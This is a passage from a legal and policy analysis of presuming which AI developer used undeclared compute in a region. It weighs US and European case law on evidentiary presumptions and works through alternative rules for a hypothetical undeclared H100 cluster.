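Market shares also change. In an illustration by Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's capacity, and their combined share grows by a third each year, reaching 40% in two and a half years and about 80% in five. By then, a guess that an unidentified chip served one of the two would usually be right, but it would not identify which one. If other developers caught up instead, a presumption based on 2025 figures would become less accurate every year.

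### What American courts require of a presumption

The argument that the developer holds the records has a close precedent in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Tot v. United States* (1943). A federal law made it a crime for anyone convicted of a violent offence to receive a gun in interstate commerce. The law presumed that any such person who had a gun had received it in interstate commerce after the law took effect in July 1938. Tot, who had a loaded pistol, testified that he had bought it in 1933 or 1934. The government defended the presumption partly by arguing that he was better placed than prosecutors to prove where the gun came from.

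The court agreed that Tot knew the facts best but held that this was not enough to justify the presumption. An accused person nearly always knows at least as much about the facts as the prosecutor, so the same reasoning would let a legislature presume guilt from an indictment alone. The defendant's easier access to evidence counts only if there is a "rational connection" in common experience between the fact proved and the fact presumed, and only if having to produce the evidence causes no unfairness or hardship.

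In *Leary v. United States*, the U.S. Supreme Court set a stricter test for presumptions in criminal cases. It required "substantial assurance" that the presumed fact is more likely than not to follow from the proved one. The court struck down a presumption that anyone who possessed marijuana knew it had been illegally imported.

The Leary opinion also discusses two earlier cases about illegal stills that are closer to the regional rule. In the first, the court let juries infer from a man's presence at a working still that he was helping to run the business. In the second, it did not let them infer that he possessed the still, because his presence did not show what he did there. The regional rule requires a larger inference, because the agency has not even shown that the developer was present where the missing chips are.

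In *Turner v. United States* (1970), the U.S. Supreme Court let jurors infer that a defendant's heroin came from abroad, because virtually all heroin in the country did. An agency that named a developer based on a 12.5% worldwide share could not make a similar claim.

The government can justify a presumption more easily in civil cases. In *Usery v. Turner Elkhorn Mining Co.* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld presumptions that helped coal miners claim compensation for lung disease after ten years in the mines. The Court asked whether the proven and presumed facts were rationally connected and whether Congress had acted in a "purely arbitrary" way. Medical evidence that the disease was noticeably common among such miners was enough. The mine operators who had to pay had employed the miners and were entitled to a hearing.

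A criminal penalty based on the regional rule would therefore almost certainly fail in an American court. A civil rule that required the developer only to produce some evidence might survive, because a judge could find it rational to expect a region's largest tenant to hold more undeclared chips than a randomly chosen company. That rule might still identify the wrong company most of the time, so lawmakers who care about accuracy would need a stricter test than the Constitution requires.

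They would also have to keep the rule up to date. The court noted in Leary that a law based on declared facts is open to challenge once those facts no longer exist, and shares of AI capacity can change within a few years. In *Yee Hem v. United States* (1925), the court said that a presumption must not deprive a party of the right to present its defence. A developer could have that right and still have no useful defence if other companies held all the relevant records.

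### A padlocked trunk in Paris

European human rights law also permits presumptions within limits. The leading case is the European Court of Human Rights' *Salabiaku v. France* (1988). Amosi Salabiaku went to Roissy airport in Paris to collect a parcel he expected to contain African food. He took a padlocked trunk with no name on it, although an airline official had suggested he leave it. Customs officers found 10 kg of cannabis under a false bottom.

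The food parcel turned up in Brussels two days later, and a French appeal court acquitted him of importing drugs because he might have believed the trunk was his. But it upheld his conviction for a customs offence and his fine of 100,000 francs. Under French customs law, anyone who possesses smuggled goods is liable unless an event beyond their control excuses them.

The European judges unanimously found no breach of the presumption of innocence. They held that states must keep criminal presumptions within "reasonable limits" that reflect what is at stake and preserve the rights of the defence. French officials had to prove possession first. Salabiaku could then have escaped liability by showing, for example, that he could not possibly have known what the trunk contained. The French courts had also weighed the evidence before convicting him.

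He had walked through customs with the trunk and told officers that it was his. The French officials had to prove that he possessed the trunk, but the agency in the imagined region cannot show that the developer ever possessed any of the missing chips.

*Presumption of innocence*, a guide by the registry of the European Court of Human Rights, adds that the burden can shift to the defence once there is a prima facie case, meaning enough evidence to call for an answer. A court may breach the presumption of innocence if it imposes an "unattainable burden of proof". The developer would have a good argument that there was no prima facie case against it and that the burden was unattainable. However, these protections mainly concern criminal charges, and a government might try to avoid them by calling its penalty administrative. That might not work, because European judges also look at the nature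 and severity of a penalty.

### Proving that a developer used nothing else

The developer could contest the presumption by giving an auditor its contracts, list of subsidiaries and bank records. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, renting 100,000 H100s would cost about $146 million a month, which is difficult to hide in a company's accounts. If the audit had an 80% chance of finding such payments where they existed, a clean result would lower a 12.5% probability that the developer was using the capacity to just under 3%, giving the agency good reason to look elsewhere.

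Under a rule that shifts the burden of persuasion to the developer, a clean audit might not be enough, because the agency could reply that an investor or an undisclosed affiliate had paid the rent. The developer would then need other companies' records to settle the matter. It may not know which companies to ask, and those companies would usually have to refuse.

*Compute Monitoring* (Lu 2025), a law journal article on American constitutional limits, describes how strictly the big cloud companies protect their customers' data. Amazon discloses customers' content only when a law or binding order requires it, and Microsoft waits for a valid subpoena or court order. Customers can also keep their own encryption keys or use "confidential computing", in which special hardware protects data even while chips process it. A developer could not obtain another customer's training data from Amazon, and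 even Amazon might be unable to read it.

An agency has more power. Lu argues that the government could probably compel a provider to report a customer's name, payment details and internet addresses, along with how much computation the customer used and when. American courts generally hold that people have no constitutional right to privacy in routine records they voluntarily give a business, such as the phone numbers they dial. Providers already collect these customer details, and requiring them to disclose plain facts seldom violates their freedom of speech.

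The government would find it much harder to demand what the customer stores or computes. Lu thinks that encrypted content is probably protected against warrantless searches, and that forcing a provider to write decryption software would be compelled speech. Neither point is settled. The legal scholar Orin Kerr has argued that encryption does not create a right to privacy, and other commentators deny that purely functional code is speech. Apple fought a similar demand from the FBI over a locked phone in 2016, but the FBI got into the phone another way before the courts could decide.

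Lu also distinguishes between reporting and searching. A provider that passes on what it already knows usually remains a private party. If the law makes it search customers' data for signs of dangerous training, it may become an agent of the government, and the constitutional limits on police searches would apply to it. A duty to hand over billing records is less likely to have this effect than a duty to investigate.

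The records that identify a user are the ones an agency can most easily demand, but a developer with no connection to the computing capacity cannot get them. Presuming that the developer is the user puts the burden of proof on the party with less access to the evidence, whereas the main argument for the presumption is that the burden should fall on the party with more.

Presuming the type of use can be fairer. A provider cannot normally inspect a customer's code or data, as Heim and colleagues noted, but the customer can. Once it has proved that a developer used a particular cluster, the agency can reasonably expect the developer to explain what it ran there.

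### One cluster under six rules

Other rules could discourage silence without using a region as the starting point. Suppose inspectors find an undeclared cluster of 8,000 H100s that ran for 90 days. The law requires owners to declare their clusters and developers to report any training run above 10²⁵ FLOP. The owner leased all the chips to a reseller, which sublet 2,000 to the region's largest developer and 6,000 to a small laboratory. The developer used its chips to run a chatbot. The laboratory, which has the same parent company as the reseller, secretly trained a model with 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At first, the agency knows only where the cluster is and who owns it.

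| Rule | Trigger | What the rule presumes or requires | Who must answer | What evidence answers it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regional presumption | Unexplained capacity in a region where the developer is the largest tenant | That the developer used all the chips for a reportable run | The developer | Mostly other companies' records |
| Duty to name users | Owning or reletting chips | A list of customers, chips and dates | The owner, then the reseller | Leases and billing records |
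| Presumption from a specific link | A lease, or ownership of a subsidiary | That the tenant had access to the leased chips, or that the parent controlled the subsidiary | The tenant or the parent | A sublease, or proof that the subsidiary acted independently |
| Presumption after refusal | Failure to answer a specific order without a good reason | That the company controlled the chips it will not account for | The company that refused | The records it withheld |
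| Shared responsibility | An agreement to train a model together | That the partners' computation counts as one run | The coordinator for the total, each partner for its share | Proof that they trained separate models |
| Inquiry without penalty | Reasonable suspicion | Nothing | Anyone likely to know | Any information that identifies the users |

### What the regional rule would do

Under the regional presumption, the agency would be right that the developer used the cluster but wrong about 6,000 of the chips and about the training run. The developer could produce its own sublease and chatbot logs, but it would also need the laboratory's sublease to clear itself completely. The laboratory would have no reason to come forward.

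### Making the owner name its users

If owners had to name their users, the owner would name the reseller. The duty would have to apply to the reseller as well, or the inquiry would stop there. The reseller's records would show 2,000 chips for the developer and 6,000 for the laboratory.

From those numbers, the agency would know whom to ask for training logs without reading anyone's code. In 16-bit format, the developer's 2,000 chips could have performed only 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days even at 56% utilization, so the developer could not have done a reportable run with them alone. The laboratory could have passed the reporting threshold at 22% utilization.

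Heim and colleagues see this kind of record keeping as a way to link computing use to people and companies after an incident. Airlines already have to keep similar records on their passengers. To limit the intrusion, the records could contain only each customer's name and ultimate parent company, the number of chips and the dates.

This duty would not help if the reseller left its sister company off the list. But the agency could compare the 8,000 chips the owner leased out with the 2,000 the reseller accounted for, and ask about the other 6,000.

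### Presuming from a lease or common ownership

A signed lease is much better evidence than a shared region. The agency could presume that the reseller had access to all 8,000 chips until the reseller produced the subleases, which would give it a good reason to do so. The developer and the laboratory would then be responsible for the chips in their own contracts.

The presumption should cover only access to computing capacity. If a sublease also created a presumption of a reportable training run, the developer, which only ran a chatbot, would come under as much suspicion as the laboratory. The developer could rebut the presumption with its own logs, so the mistake would do less harm than under the regional rule, but the agency could avoid it by checking the size of each lease first.

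Common ownership can help the agency collect a fine. If the laboratory were a shell company with no money, the agency could prove that the laboratory broke the rule and then pursue its parent, as in the European cartel cases.

### Presuming only after a refusal

Suppose the reseller names the developer but refuses to say who rented the other 6,000 chips. A court could order it to answer and, if it still refused, presume that the reseller itself controlled those chips. This presumption would be wrong about who used them, but the reseller could correct it at any time by producing one contract. The burden would therefore fall on the company withholding the answer from the agency.

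The rule would need exceptions for companies that cannot answer. The owner, for example, may not know the subtenants' names, and foreign privacy law might forbid a provider from disclosing them. The order should therefore cover only particular records the company can be expected to hold, and allow time to get permission to disclose them. It should also come from a court or another body independent of the investigators.

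The consequences of a refusal should match what the company withheld. The reseller's refusal to identify a customer supports a presumption that the reseller controlled the chips, but is little evidence that anyone trained a model on them. If the agency proved that the laboratory had access to 6,000 chips and the laboratory then refused to show its logs, the agency could reasonably infer that the laboratory had trained a model on them. A refusal is a less suitable basis for a criminal conviction because protection against self-incrimination is part of the presumption of innocence, according to the European Court of Human Rights' guide.

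### Sharing responsibility for a joint model

Shared responsibility would not apply to the facts so far. The developer and the laboratory rented from the same reseller but had no joint project, so combining their computation would give the total for a training run that never happened.

If they had agreed to train one model with all 8,000 chips, the total would have been about 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer's share alone, 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, would be below the threshold. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) would treat organisations in a formal partnership as one developer, so the whole run would count. It would also count computation that a developer buys from others. The rented chips seem to belong in that category, which would not make the reseller a partner merely because it was paid.

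Casper and colleagues propose that developers keep itemised accounts for auditors and justify any estimates they use. In a joint project, each partner could list its chips, hours and computation. The coordinator would be responsible for the total, and each partner for the accuracy of its own entry. If a partner laboratory falsified its figures, the developer would not automatically share the blame. The paper leaves crowdsourced training to more detailed standards, and the main difficulty there would be deciding whether hundreds of volunteers count as partners.

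### Asking without accusing

A 12.5% suspicion is much too weak to justify a penalty, but it is strong enough to justify a letter from the agency asking the region's largest developer whether it used the cluster and from whom it rented. The developer could truthfully reply that it sublet 2,000 chips from the reseller, which would give the agency the name it needed. The main attraction of the regional rule is that it makes use of the developer's knowledge, and a letter does this without making the developer liable for what it does not know.

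A letter of inquiry would take up some of an innocent company's staff time, and would do more harm if it became public and alarmed the company's customers. The agency should therefore keep the letter private or make clear that it has reached no conclusion. When criminal proceedings are under way, the European Court of Human Rights distinguishes between officials who voice a suspicion and those who present a suspect as guilty.

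The laboratory could ignore a voluntary question or lie in reply. The inquiry would work better if a false answer carried a penalty and the agency could issue a formal order when a laboratory didn't answer. The presumption after refusal would then apply only to companies that had had two chances to explain.

### When there is nobody to ask

All five alternatives need a person or company to start with. If a shell company with no staff and no traceable customers owned the 8,000 chips, the agency could locate the hardware but find nobody to answer its inquiries. The regional rule is both appealing and dangerous because it would at least produce a name.

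An agency with suitable legal powers could instead act against the hardware, disconnecting the cluster and returning it only to someone who proved ownership and identified the users. The burden of proof would then fall on whoever wanted the chips back, who would probably have the necessary documents. The European Court of Human Rights' guide notes that the presumption of innocence does not apply to confiscation proceedings that require no conviction, although the owner would still need a fair hearing. Innocent tenants could lose their service in the meantime, so the agency would have to let them move their work elsewhere.

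The agency could disconnect only chips that inspectors had found. So far, the 100,000 in the imagined region are just the difference between an estimate and a set of declarations.
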